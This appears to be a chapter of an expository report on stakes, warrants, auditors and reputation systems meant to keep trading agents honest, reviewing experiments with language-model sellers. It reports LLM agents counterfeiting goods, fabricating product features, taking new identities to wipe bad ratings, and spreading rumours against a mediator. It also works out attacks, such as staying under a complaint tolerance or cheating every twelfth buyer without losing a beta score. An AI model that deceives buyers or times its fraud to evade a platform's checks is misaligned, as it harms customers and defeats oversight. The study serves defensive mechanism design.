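Suppose Tern stakes $50 on the company number in a report being genuine, and a challenge costs $5. If the checker is reliable, a buyer gains on average by challenging whenever it thinks the number is more than 10% likely to be false. Fabricating a report earns Tern $4 more than honest work, so the stake deters fabrication if more than 8% of fakes are successfully challenged. A rival that challenges genuine reports loses $5 each time.

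The $50 must cover only one report. If the same money backed all hundred reports in the large order, Tern would risk $50 to gain an extra $400. Warrants also don't suit sales of a few cents, since even a cheap check would cost more than the sale.

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports economic benefits from warrants in controlled online experiments. Boston University, which hosts the project, describes a market in which sellers choose their quality and price and decide whether to warrant a claim, while buyers have limited budgets and can challenge what they read. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) studies a market of language-model agents instead.

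AEI, a US think tank, points out that a false claim with a warrant may at first be more convincing than one without. False claims without warrants also remain in the market. A purchasing agent could ignore all claims without warrants, but it would then ignore many true ones.

### Sellers who can't afford a stake

A stake can keep out an honest operator that has skill but no savings. Making the stake proportional to business removes much of this barrier at the start. If the stake is 59% of weekly business, a newcomer with $10 of business a week needs only $5.90. A proportional stake also gives an operator no reason to split its business among Sybil identities, because a hundred agents with $10 each need the same total stake as one with $1,000.

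The stake becomes harder to fund as a seller grows. The stake for $1,000 a week equals almost ten weeks of fees, before any costs. A marketplace could let the seller build up the stake from withheld earnings, which would slow the seller's growth but wouldn't require savings. Eight R recommends adjusting stakes to a seller's history as well as to the value of the project, but a discount for a good record again helps a bot that is about to leave.

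A marketplace can also cap the stake and make good standing more valuable. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) studies networks whose members supply hardware, such as data storage or wireless coverage. In one example, deterrence requires a loss of 20 units, but members can stake only 10. The network makes up the difference by paying members in good standing 10.53 units more per period than members on probation, a premium worth 10 units when discounted by one period. In an agent marketplace, buyers would probably fund that premium.

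### Evaluators who are wrong or corrupt

Every penalty also falls on some honest sellers. In Qazi's model, the total penalty must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the *detection gap*, which is how much more often cheats fail an audit than honest sellers do. Suppose an audit fails half of Tern's fabricated reports and 5% of its genuine ones. The gap is then 45 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least $8.89 to deter a $4 gain. If the marketplace audits only one report in ten, the minimum rises to $88.89.

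Less frequent audits require an honest Tern to lock up ten times as much money, while its loss to mistakes stays at about 44 cents per report. More accurate audits reduce both amounts, so they are a better answer to mistaken evaluators than a larger stake.

An evaluator may also take a bribe. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide a case however it likes, and advise using reputation or stakes for valuable jobs. In the forum discussion of their draft, one participant described a system that chooses evaluators partly at random, so a client can't pick a friendly one. Evaluators in that system must post a stake and wait before they can serve, and they lose the stake if they judge badly.

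The same participant notes that this loss must exceed the gain from corruption. If the $1,000 for the hundred reports is in escrow, Tern would pay up to $400 to have fakes approved, since honest work would earn it $600 anyway. A seller that can't do the work at all would pay up to $1,000. If later checks expose one corrupt ruling in four, an evaluator needs $1,600 at stake to refuse the smaller bribe and $4,000 to refuse the larger one.

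Someone then has to judge the evaluators. *TRUST* (2026), a proposed system for auditing AI services, counts an auditor's vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus. An auditor earns R for a correct vote and may lose P for an incorrect one. If ε is the honest auditor's error rate and z is the chance of a penalty after an error, its average payoff is

(1 − ε)R − εPz.

The chance z of a penalty after an error is higher for auditors with worse records. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward R is $1 and the penalty P is $10. An auditor that errs on 5% of easy cases, with a 12% chance of a penalty after an error, earns an average of about 89 cents a case. On hard cases, with a 40% error rate and a 26% chance of a penalty, it loses 44 cents a case. Honest auditors would therefore avoid hard cases. If only one auditor notices a false company number, it also risks a penalty for being right,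 so the marketplace needs occasional checks against the company register.

### Work that nobody can check

As fakes improve, their failure rate in audits gets closer to that of genuine reports. If fabricated reports fail only 10% of the time and genuine ones still fail 5%, the penalty needed to deter a $4 gain rises to $80, and wrongly failed audits cost an honest Tern an average of $4 of its $6 profit per report. If both fail equally often, no stake deters fabrication, because a cheat is no more likely to lose it than an honest seller. Qazi proves this for any system that bases penalties only on whether the seller passed or failed.

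He regards networks that sell AI computation as the hardest case, since a cheap model can imitate the output of an expensive one. Increasing the stake doesn't help there until audits improve, so he recommends working first on methods that verify which computation the seller ran. His proof also allows evidence more detailed than a single pass or fail.

A stake is practical for the parts of a supplier report that somebody can check. Tern can guarantee that the company number exists, the register extract is current and each lawsuit appears in the court's records. It can't usefully guarantee its opinion that the supplier is well managed. A buyer that pays for such an opinion can't use a stake to find out whether Tern did the thinking, but it can still limit the size of the order.

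## Experiments with trading language-model agents

The calculations so far assume that a seller chooses the most profitable action. A seller built on a language model decides by generating text in response to a prompt, so it may overlook a profitable fraud or decline to commit it. Several research teams have put such agents into small simulated markets to see when they cheat and which rules restrain them.

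The best test of the cooperate-then-defect strategy would be a market where sellers can build a good record, win business because of it, and then choose when to cheat. The experiments below differ greatly in how closely they match such a market.

### A market with and without warrants

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* presents TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market in which ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. All of them run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each round, a seller has $18 to spend on production and decides how many units to make, whether each is high or low quality, and which quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's counts of good and bad ratings, and they learn the true quality after paying. The market sets the prices.

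| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | $4 | $2 |
| Price | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |

The buyer and seller each earn $4 from an honest sale of a high-quality unit. A seller that passes off a low-quality unit as high quality earns $6, and the buyer loses $4.

In half of the main comparison, sellers could also attach an $8 warrant to a claim of high quality. A buyer who receives a low-quality unit can challenge the claim for $1 and collect the $8. If buyers successfully challenge a share p of these counterfeits, a counterfeit with a warrant earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is more than a quarter. Buyers have good reason to challenge, because they already know the quality of what they received and gain $7 from a successful challenge.

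The one-quarter figure compares single units, but the $18 budget pays for nine low-quality units and only four high-quality ones. Nine counterfeits with warrants earn 54 − 72p dollars, where p is the share of them that buyers challenge. The best honest use of the budget, four high-quality units and one low-quality unit, earns $17. If posting a warrant uses none of the budget, buyers must challenge slightly more than half of the counterfeits for honest selling to earn more over a whole round.

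The table shows the averages over five runs of each market.

| Per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. Both sides did better because sellers made more high-quality units, which create more value.

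The low rate of cheating without warrants is harder to explain. Every listed unit sold in both markets, so no seller lost business because of a bad rating. A seller that cared only about profit would have made only counterfeits from the first round. With each buyer limited to spending $60 per round, ten such sellers would have earned about $3,800 a run, three times what the GPT-4o sellers earned. Their prompt told them that a higher rating might attract more buyers, so they may have been trying to protect their ratings.

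The buyers were also too trusting. A buyer who understood the sellers' incentives would reject any claim of high quality that came without a warrant. If all buyers did this, honest sellers would attach warrants to prove themselves, and the ratings-only market would shrink until it held only low-quality goods advertised as low quality.

It's also unclear how the warrants worked. The reported profits are exactly what sellers would have earned if no buyer had ever won a challenge. Either sellers left the warrants off their counterfeits, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals leave out the forfeits. Cheating may therefore have dropped because of the threat of a penalty, or because a prompt spelled out the penalty, and not because sellers had lost money.

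Sellers in the warrant market each made about 3.6 high-quality units per round, using about $15 of their $18. The remaining $3 or so wouldn't cover even one $8 stake. If most of those units had warrants, posting them must have cost nothing, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when honest sellers have to fund their stakes.

### Stated intent and actual conduct

In the ratings-only market, the team also interviewed every seller in every round. Each question described an opportunity and offered two answers, one exploitative and one honest or cautious. The team kept the answers out of the agents' memory so that they wouldn't influence later trades.

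| Opportunity in the question | Share of exploitative answers |
|---|---|
| Sell low quality if this were the final round | 100% |
| Take a new identity after many bad reviews | 63.4% |
| Sell low quality while buyers have no information | 43.4% |
| Cut prices to gain a high reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Cheat while ratings are delayed | 16.2% |

The 100% result is weaker evidence than it looks that these agents plan to cheat at the end. Sellers had to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputation, and the exploitative answer included a reason to choose it, which was to maximise profit. In the question about a new identity, every seller had to suppose it had a record of fraud and bad reviews, whether or not it did. The question about price cuts described something the sellers couldn't do, since the market set the prices.

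The sellers cheated much less in the final round than their answers suggested, though their prompts showed the round number and the total, so they knew it was the last. Had they all acted on their answers, they could have made ninety low-quality units between them. In the ratings-only runs of the main comparison, they averaged 10 to 13 low-quality units in every round after the first, and never fewer than 13 high-quality ones. The team did find that the sellers wrote more about deception when reasoning about counterfeits in rounds 8 to 10. This recalls the complaints that eBay sellers drew just before they left, but the output figures show no rush to cheat at the end.

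The sellers acted on their interest in new identities. From a certain round on, the market let them wipe their ratings and re-enter. They did so 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, even though a clean record brought no extra sales.

The paper gives two different figures for what appears to be the same ratings-only market, which makes all these results less certain. In the main comparison, sellers listed 45.8 counterfeits per run, but the figure reported alongside the interview results is 131.6, or 26.2% of their listings. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than the whole reported effect of warrants.

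### A price war and a chat channel

The team then tested whether bad news would push sellers into fraud. At the start of a run, it posted a message in a channel that all sellers could read and write in. The message reported higher platform fees, price cuts by rivals, or a loan payment that the seller couldn't cover.

| Message | Counterfeits, ratings only | Counterfeits, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
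| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Debt | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants nearly eliminated cheating in two cases but had little effect during the price war. The paper attributes this to price wars squeezing honest margins. But in the simulation, the price-war message didn't change any price or cost, and an honest high-quality sale still earned $4. If the weaker effect is real, GPT-4o was responding to a story about thin margins. The weaker effect may also be due to chance, because the number of counterfeits varied by about seven or eight between runs of the same market.

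With ratings only, sellers under financial pressure sold fewer than ten counterfeits per run, compared with 45.8 in the main comparison. That drop is larger than the one warrants produced. But the pressured sellers also had a channel, which sellers in the main comparison lacked, according to the paper's main text (one passage in the appendix describes the setup differently). Because the experiment introduced the channel and the financial pressure together, it can't separate their effects.

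In theory, messages that bind nobody and change no payoff should not affect how a seller acts. But agents that announce their plans to one another may prefer to announce honest ones and then follow them. The researchers have designed a follow-up that could test this. Sellers would declare a truthful or deceptive strategy before each round, and the researchers would compare the declarations with the listings.

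### Eight rules for a barter market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared a wider set of rules and deliberately included agents that cheated. The market had three goods and 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce only one good. Producing a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods raised it by 3, so swapping one unit for another left each side with a net gain of 2. There was no money, and stored goods shrank by 20% each round, so agents had to keep trading.

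An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and sending nothing. It could trade with and privately message only its seven to nine neighbours, but it could send public messages to everyone. It saw its own past dealings with each partner. Every agent was told in its prompt that it owed the others no loyalty and should maximise its own gains.

The researchers ran this market for 200 rounds under eight conditions.

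| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Communication only | Agents can talk, but nothing enforces a promise. |
| Global Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's score, which starts at 1. After a trade, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent delivered. |
| Contracting | Two agents can sign a contract, and an agent that breaks it pays the other 6. |
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a trade if both agents hand it over. |
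| Governance | A program looks for frequent defection, low production and too few trades. It warns an agent, then fines it 2, 4 and 6, then suspends it for three rounds. |
| Network Rewiring | Agents can drop neighbours and ask for new ones, using public reputation scores. |
| Costly Sanctions | An agent can anonymously spend 1 to take 3 away from another. |
| Judicial | An agent pays 1 to file a complaint. If the defendant is guilty, it pays 5 and the victim receives 3. A false complaint costs the filer another 2. |

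Only the original 18 agents traded for the first 50 rounds. Ng and Shen then added four defectors at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight at round 151, bringing the total to 16 defectors among 34 agents. The next table shows the average cumulative gain of an honest agent, meaning any agent the researchers hadn't planted as a defector.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50 (no planted defectors) | Rounds 151–200 (16 planted defectors) | All 200 rounds |
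|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network Rewiring | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracting | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global Reputation | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly Sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market with a reputation score, Global Reputation, had a lower total than the market with no rule. But it was already 35 points behind before the first planted defector arrived, and it was 27 points behind in the last 50 rounds, so its low total is weak evidence of how well a reputation score copes with defectors. With only one run per condition, the initial gap could also be due to chance.

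The evidence for mediation is stronger, because its lead over communication alone grew from 41 points in the first 50 rounds to 124 in the last 50.

### Why Mediation came first

At the start, the agents proposed rules for the mediator and voted on them. If both sides handed a trade to the mediator, it could carry out the swap so that neither could defect. If only one side did, the chosen rule might cancel the trade. Using the mediator took one action and cost nothing, so an agent that meant to deliver lost nothing by using it. Agents sent 57.8% of their trades through the mediator, and Ng and Shen report no defections in the other trades.

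Contracts were also meant to protect agents, but they required more steps. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire unanswered. Of the 3,330 that came due, one side broke 708. Agents completed only 2,717 trades in the contract market, compared with 8,330 under Mediation and 12,563 with communication alone. Ng and Shen associate more trade with higher gains, but honest agents earned more under Mediation than with communication alone, although there were about a third fewer trades, so the safety of trades also matters.

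Punishment by other agents did worst. An agent that spends 1 to sanction a defector bears the whole cost, while all the defector's future trading partners share the benefit, so each agent does better by letting others punish.

The complaint rule shouldn't have had this problem, because a victim with a sound case pays 1 and receives 3. If p is the chance of winning, filing gains

3p − 1 − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 3,

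which is positive when p is above 60%. The adjudicator checked complaints against a public record of trades, so real victims should usually have been well above that. They still rarely filed. Ng and Shen blame the fee and the fine for false complaints, and if they are right, the agents were more cautious than their own payoffs justified.

Mediation resembles escrow with an evaluator that never makes a mistake. The program could guarantee a swap because it controlled both sides' goods and could distinguish one good from another. Like an escrow evaluator, it couldn't protect Tern's customers without a way to check the reports.

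### Attacking the mediator

In the second phase, Ng and Shen attacked only the Mediation market. They let DeepSeek-V3 write the planted defectors' messages and tried six versions of the instructions. Under the most damaging version, the defectors spread uncheckable suspicions about honest agents and sent them offers that wasted their time. As a result, trades between honest agents in rounds 51 to 100 fell by 28.5%, from 1,912 to 1,367.

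Honest agents gained 1,350 over the whole run instead of 1,556, or 13.3% less. Their gains stayed positive in every round, and Ng and Shen conclude that the mechanism can be "bent but not broken".

The size of the loss is uncertain. In the run with the weakest attack, honest agents gained 14% more than they had with the simple defectors. Ng and Shen suggest that the attackers accidentally made trading easier, but the rise is unexplained and as large as the worst loss, which suggests that single runs vary a lot.

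Ng and Shen call a mechanism robust if, under the strongest attack, it leaves honest agents better off than they would be under the same attack in a market with no mechanism. They didn't test a market with no mechanism under that attack. Honest agents kept more under the attack than they had with communication alone and simple defectors (1,350 compared with 1,209), but the same rumours might have done either more or less damage in a market without a mediator.

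No planted defector in either phase built trust by cooperating first, so a victim had the defection on record after one trade. In the first phase, Ng and Shen programmed the defectors to defect on every trade and to produce goods only as bait. In the strongest attack of the second phase, the language model controlled what the attackers said and how they voted on the mediator's rules, but fixed code still made them defect whenever they traded.

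### A penalty based only on complaints

A program can easily check whether a barter partner delivered, but few platforms can check every claim in a product listing. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for a platform whose only evidence is complaints, some of them mistaken. Their sellers are language models that write listings for products from real catalogues. A seller *fabricates* when it advertises a feature that the product doesn't have.

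Sellers instructed to be honest but under pressure to beat rivals still had fabrication rates between 63% and 80%. Four language models acting as shoppers offered little protection, preferring a listing with invented features to an honest one in about 80% or more of their choices.

The penalty, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

after each round. D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform tolerates, and c sets the overall strength. The number λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations. In the experiments, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. Reputation also recovers a little each round, and sellers with higher reputations sell more.

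Suppose c = 1. A seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. At a complaint rate of 12.5%, the excess is 5 percentage points, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 × 0.05 = 0.23, and a seller with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.14.

The tolerance protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. To set it, the platform takes the sellers with the lowest complaint rates, assumes the complaints against them are mistaken, and adds a margin. This works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group in the market. The platform is more severe with trusted sellers because buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain less often. A platform can't measure that effect from complaints alone, so Yang and colleagues had to assume its size.

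The experiments compared the CARP penalty with several alternatives in markets of 30 sellers, using four language models and 30 different selections of products. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the beta score, 91% under a flat penalty, and 89% under CARP without the tolerance. CARP also produced the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers on all four models.

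### What made the sellers more honest

The penalty reduced the harm from lying sellers mainly by cutting their sales. To see whether it also changed what sellers wrote, Yang and colleagues added a reflection step. After a round in which a seller's reputation fell, the program added a short note to the seller's prompt. The note attributed the fall to the seller's last change to its listing and instructed the seller to reverse it. It didn't mention honesty or fabrication. A second version kept a reminder in the prompt for the rest of the run.

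They compared four groups of sellers:

| Penalty | Note in the prompt | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | Neutral note of the same length | Almost none |
| Yes | Neutral note of the same length | Almost none |
| Yes | Note about the fall in reputation, with the lasting reminder | Large drop |

Fabrication was lower in the last group than in the group with a neutral note and no penalty. It was lower by 57 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and 62 for Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Explaining in every prompt that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales worked less well, leaving fabrication near 50%.

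Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to self-interest, since sellers lied freely when lying carried no penalty and stopped when it lost them sales. But the sellers in the third group also lost sales and kept lying. The note told sellers to undo their last change, so some of the effect may come from sellers following that instruction. The neutral note asked only for a review of layout and workflow, so the comparison can't rule this out.

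An open marketplace couldn't rely on the note, because each operator controls its agent's prompt. An operator that profits from false claims would leave the note out. The platform could still impose the penalty, but without the note, the penalty reduces liars' sales and barely changes what they write.

Without the lasting reminder, sellers became honest when their reputation fell and started fabricating again once it recovered. This looks like the cycles of trust and exploitation in Liu and Skrzypacz's model, but it happened because a note appeared and disappeared, not because the sellers were waiting for a better moment to cheat.

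The experiments included one strategic seller. Yang and colleagues told it that the platform did not penalize a small rate of complaints and instructed it to stay just below that rate, but did not give it the number. It misjudged badly, fabricating 47% to 77% of the features it added, and its reputation collapsed. Under CARP it still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A seller that calculated perfectly would mislead only 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common, and would never lose any reputation. A more capable model might therefore do less damage per round but continue indefinitely.

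### Reputation without a central score

Other experiments let agents form opinions of one another. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes RepuNet, a system in which each agent keeps a written opinion and a score from −1 to 1 for every agent it knows about. Agents can share their opinions as gossip, and after each encounter they decide whether to stay connected to their partner.

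The test used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some instructed to be selfish and others to be public-spirited. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme, and made investments in which one agent could break an agreement about how to divide the proceeds. The table shows the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds, over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
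|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation had a large effect, and gossip added little. Ren and colleagues analysed the gossip in the energy-saving game and found that about 90% of it was positive. That would be a weakness in a market with cheats, because buyers need to hear complaints and an operator can easily fake praise. Ren and colleagues describe no planted attacker, so their results show that reputation can keep a mixed group cooperating, but not that it withstands an agent trying to exploit it.

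Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gave all their agents selfish goals and relied on public gossip. Part of their work concerns a game in which one agent can give up c to provide another with a larger benefit b. The two then switch roles and move on to new partners, and no pair ever meets twice. An agent that gives now loses c and can expect to receive b one period later if its reputation is good. Giving is worthwhile when βb ≥ c, or

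β ≥ c/b.

Zhu and colleagues prove that public gossip can sustain cooperation when the game has no fixed end, recipients report truthfully, and the discount factor is high enough. If a donor gives up 1 and the recipient gains 5, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough. Cooperation can still fail under these conditions, because if everyone ignores the gossip, no one has a reason to give. If everyone knows when the game will end, selfish agents defect from the start, as backward induction predicts.

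The ALIGN system lets a witness publish a written judgement in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In reported tests on eight language models, ALIGN raised cooperation, and agents gradually shut out persistent defectors. Agents could also compare these judgements with their own experience, which gave them some protection against lies.

Zhu and colleagues report that reasoning models cooperated only when reputation made it worthwhile, while ordinary chat models often cooperated even when it left them worse off. Ng and Shen cite a similar gap in an experiment on contributions to a common fund, where reasoning models contributed 27% to 63% of the time and others 69% to 94%. GPT-4o's restraint in TruthMarketTwin may not predict how newer models would behave, since they might detect that ratings had no effect on sales and cheat from the first round.

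CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues (2026), covers more models but simpler games. According to Ng and Shen's summary, it tested repeated play, reputation, contracts and mediation on six families of language models in four social dilemmas. Every model defected when none of these was in place, and contracts and mediation worked best. Mediation also worked best in the barter market, but contracts did worse there than communication alone. Delays and refusals made contracts less effective in that market, and a single game gives agents little opportunity for either.

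### How a patient cheat would have fared

None of these experiments describes a planted seller that first earns trust and then cheats.

| Experiment | Did a good record bring business? | Who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* | No, every unit sold | Sellers that chose freely each round |
| Ng and Shen | Yes, agents could refuse known defectors | Planted agents that defected on every trade |
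| Yang and colleagues | Yes, sales rose with reputation | Sellers that invented features, including one told to stay under the tolerance |
| Ren and colleagues | Yes, agents dropped disreputable partners | Agents that chose freely |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, through gossip | Persistent defectors |

The published rules still allow some predictions about such a seller. The Global Reputation rule works like a forgetting factor of 0.9, so an agent with a perfect score could defect twice and still have 0.81. The rule also ignores the size of a trade, so it does nothing against value imbalance.

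The governance rules penalised an agent for defecting on more than 40% of its recent trades, or three times against the same partner within five rounds. An agent that otherwise produced and traded normally, but defected on one trade in three and varied its victims, would have triggered neither rule.

CARP has a similar gap. Suppose Tern honestly fills 17 orders at $10 each and fakes one for $1,000. If only the cheated buyer complains, the complaint rate is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. That is below the 7.5% tolerance, so Tern keeps its reputation and the $1,000.

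Mediation would stop the fraud on any trade that both sides hand over to the mediator. But the prompt included advice to use the mediator when a partner had a history of defection, and a bot that cooperates first has no such history. The bot would look for partners willing to trade directly, as agents did in 42.2% of trades, and wait to defect until one of those trades.

A warrant doesn't depend on the seller's record, so a seller can lose it in the last round as easily as in the first. In TruthMarketTwin, sellers who could offer warrants made a total of 32 to 38 high-quality units per round, with no decline towards the end. However, every high-quality unit had the same price and the same $8 warrant, so no seller could build its record on low-priced sales and then cheat on an order worth far more than its warrant.

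## What a simulation can show about robustness

Designers of reputation systems usually tested them against simulated sellers that always behaved the same way or cheated at random. These tests left out sellers that cooperate first and defect later. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) instead tested five published systems against simulated sellers that cheated for profit.

### Five systems and six kinds of cheating

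The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated on half their sales at random, and a third used the attack under test. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, and an honest seller kept 25% of that price as profit. Buyers learned 14 days after paying whether the seller had delivered. They always rated truthfully, which made the test easier for the reputation systems.

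- In Tran and Cohen's system, each buyer learns only from its own purchases.
- The beta score pools every buyer's ratings.
- TRAVOS also uses the beta calculation, but a buyer with enough experience of a seller relies on that alone. Otherwise it weights other buyers' reports by how accurate they have been.
- In Yu and Singh's system, a buyer without enough experience asks its neighbours, and the calculation keeps ignorance separate from distrust.
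- Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own earlier design, makes a seller lock up "trust units" in proportion to the value of each sale. An honest sale earns more units and a fraud forfeits them.

The table shows the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. A value above 100 means cheating was more profitable than honesty.

| Attack | Tran and Cohen | Beta score | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
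|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, take a new name | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Never honest, new name after each spell of cheating | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Offer the same goods through many accounts | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| All of the deliberate attacks except many accounts | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

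The top row resembles the tests designers had been running, and four of the five systems pass, because a seller that cheats on every other sale soon has a record that shows it. The deliberate attackers timed their frauds or chose which sales to cheat on, and every system lost to at least three of them. Kerr and Cohen picked the attackers' settings arbitrarily and didn't tune them.

The many-accounts attack doesn't require fraud. If two sellers have equal scores and one lists the product through nine accounts, a buyer choosing at random picks that seller nine times in ten.

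The attackers in the bottom row didn't know which system they faced. Each ran every attack at once, using a separate account for each one. Accounts that buyers avoided cost nothing, so the attackers could profit from the attacks that worked without losing money on the rest. A listing fee or a stake on each account would weaken this tactic.

The second row shows the cooperate-then-defect strategy, which earned only 59% of an honest seller's profit against the beta score. But the table covers only days 501 to 1,000, when buyers had already found sellers they trusted and passed over the attackers' new names. It leaves out the first round of cheating, which succeeded, and an operator that wants to cheat once and leave needs only that round.

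The sellers that were never honest did much better, partly because they could advertise all 1,000 products, including those they couldn't supply. Their offers crowded out honest ones and kept buyers from finding reliable sellers. Because the two rows differ in more than the period of honesty, comparing them can't show whether building trust first helps or hurts a cheat.

TRAVOS did worse than the plain beta score against every deliberate attack. Its protection against lying reviewers slowed the spread of accurate warnings in a market where reviewers told the truth.

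### A competition won without buying reputation data

Researchers had already tried to replace designers' private tests with a shared one. *A Specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed*, published in 2005, described a simulated market for competitions and repeatable experiments. Each agent appraises paintings for clients, more accurately for some eras than for others. It can buy opinions from its rivals, who may lie, and information about those rivals' reputations.

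The 2006 competition drew 17 entries. *The ART of IAM*, by Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, describes the winner, which earned 28% more than the runner-up over the ten-game final and never bought reputation information. The rules didn't define what a reputation value meant, and with only five agents in a game, each could learn about its rivals directly. Reputation sales made up at most 0.04% of any finalist's revenue.

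All five finalists sent more opinions than they were paid for. When Teacy and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every opinion had been paid for, their agent still won, but its lead shrank from 28% to 4%, and two of the other finalists fell to the bottom.

ART could not have revealed most of the weaknesses in the table. All transactions of a given kind had the same price, so no agent could earn trust on cheap sales and cheat on an expensive one. Every agent was both buyer and seller, which made it hard to isolate the effect of a selling strategy. In another paper from the same year, Kerr and Cohen (2009) proposed turning their own simulated market into a testbed, because they thought ART suited competitions better than general evaluation.

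A testbed that covers more attacks can still mislead. Zhang (2012), in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, tested four systems against six ways of posting unfair ratings. No system withstood all six on its own, but most combinations that first discounted suspicious reviewers and then filtered out their ratings did. Zhang called these combinations robust, but the experiments support that claim only for the six attacks tested, and an attacker could try others.

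### Scripts, learners and best responses

A *scripted* attacker follows a fixed plan, such as 45 honest days followed by 15 dishonest ones. Scripts take little compute to run and are easy to repeat. A successful script shows that the simulated market has a weakness, but a failed script doesn't show that the market is robust, because a different schedule might have worked.

A *learning* attacker adjusts its plan to what has earned money so far. Kerr and Cohen explained that this is difficult because a seller gets few chances to try each plan, its profits fluctuate for other reasons, and the best plan shifts as buyers update their scores. A learner can also discover only the frauds on its list of possible actions, and the sellers Yamamoto and Hayashi simulated had only four business styles to choose from.

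In simulations with language models, researchers often do part of the agents' learning for them. Ng and Shen rewrote their attackers' prompt after each failure. Versions two to six reduced honest agents' gains by 4.3%, 6.7%, 2.4%, 2.4% and 13.3%. The last version did the most damage, so further rewriting might have produced a stronger attack.

A *best-response* attacker knows the published scoring rule and follows the most profitable plan against it. Finding that plan takes four steps.

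1. List everything that determines how buyers will treat the seller next. This is the *state*. For a beta score it is the two running totals of good and bad ratings, plus any frauds that buyers haven't discovered yet.
2. For each state and each order that may arrive, list what the seller can do (deliver, cheat, decline, or start again under a new name). Work out what each action earns and which state it leads to.
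3. Solve for the most profitable action in each state by repeated approximation, as Gatta and colleagues did with their Bellman equation.
4. Subtract what an always-honest seller would earn from the same starting point.

The difference between the best plan's profit and the profit from honesty is the most an operator can gain by cheating in the simulated market. If it is zero, no plan built from the actions the simulation allows beats honesty, which is a stronger result than the failure of any number of scripted attacks. When the market has too many states to solve exactly, a learning algorithm can search for a good plan, but the profit it finds is only a lower limit on what a cheat could earn.

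### One fraud in every twelve sales

Suppose buyers accept any seller that scores at least 0.8 on a beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. For a seller with a long record, the weights of all past ratings add up to 10. If s is the weighted number of bad ratings, the score is

(10 − s + 1) / (10 + 2) = (11 − s) / 12.

The score is at least 0.8 as long as s is no more than 1.4. An honest sale multiplies s by 0.9, while a fraud multiplies it by 0.9 and then adds 1. If the seller cheats every nth buyer, then s just after a fraud settles at

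1 + 0.9ⁿ + 0.9²ⁿ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

For n = 11 this is 1.457, and the score drops to 0.795, so buyers stop coming. For n = 12 it is 1.394, and the score never falls below 0.8005, so buyers keep coming and the seller can cheat every twelfth one forever.

Salehi-Abari and White proved results of this kind for several scores in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010). In their model, a seller rebuilds its score to a chosen level after each fraud, while the victim keeps dealing with it. For a beta score without forgetting, rebuilding to a level T takes T/(1 − T) good deals. At T = 0.8 that is four, so the seller can cheat one time in five. The seller has to know that buyers use this kind of score, but not its parameter settings.

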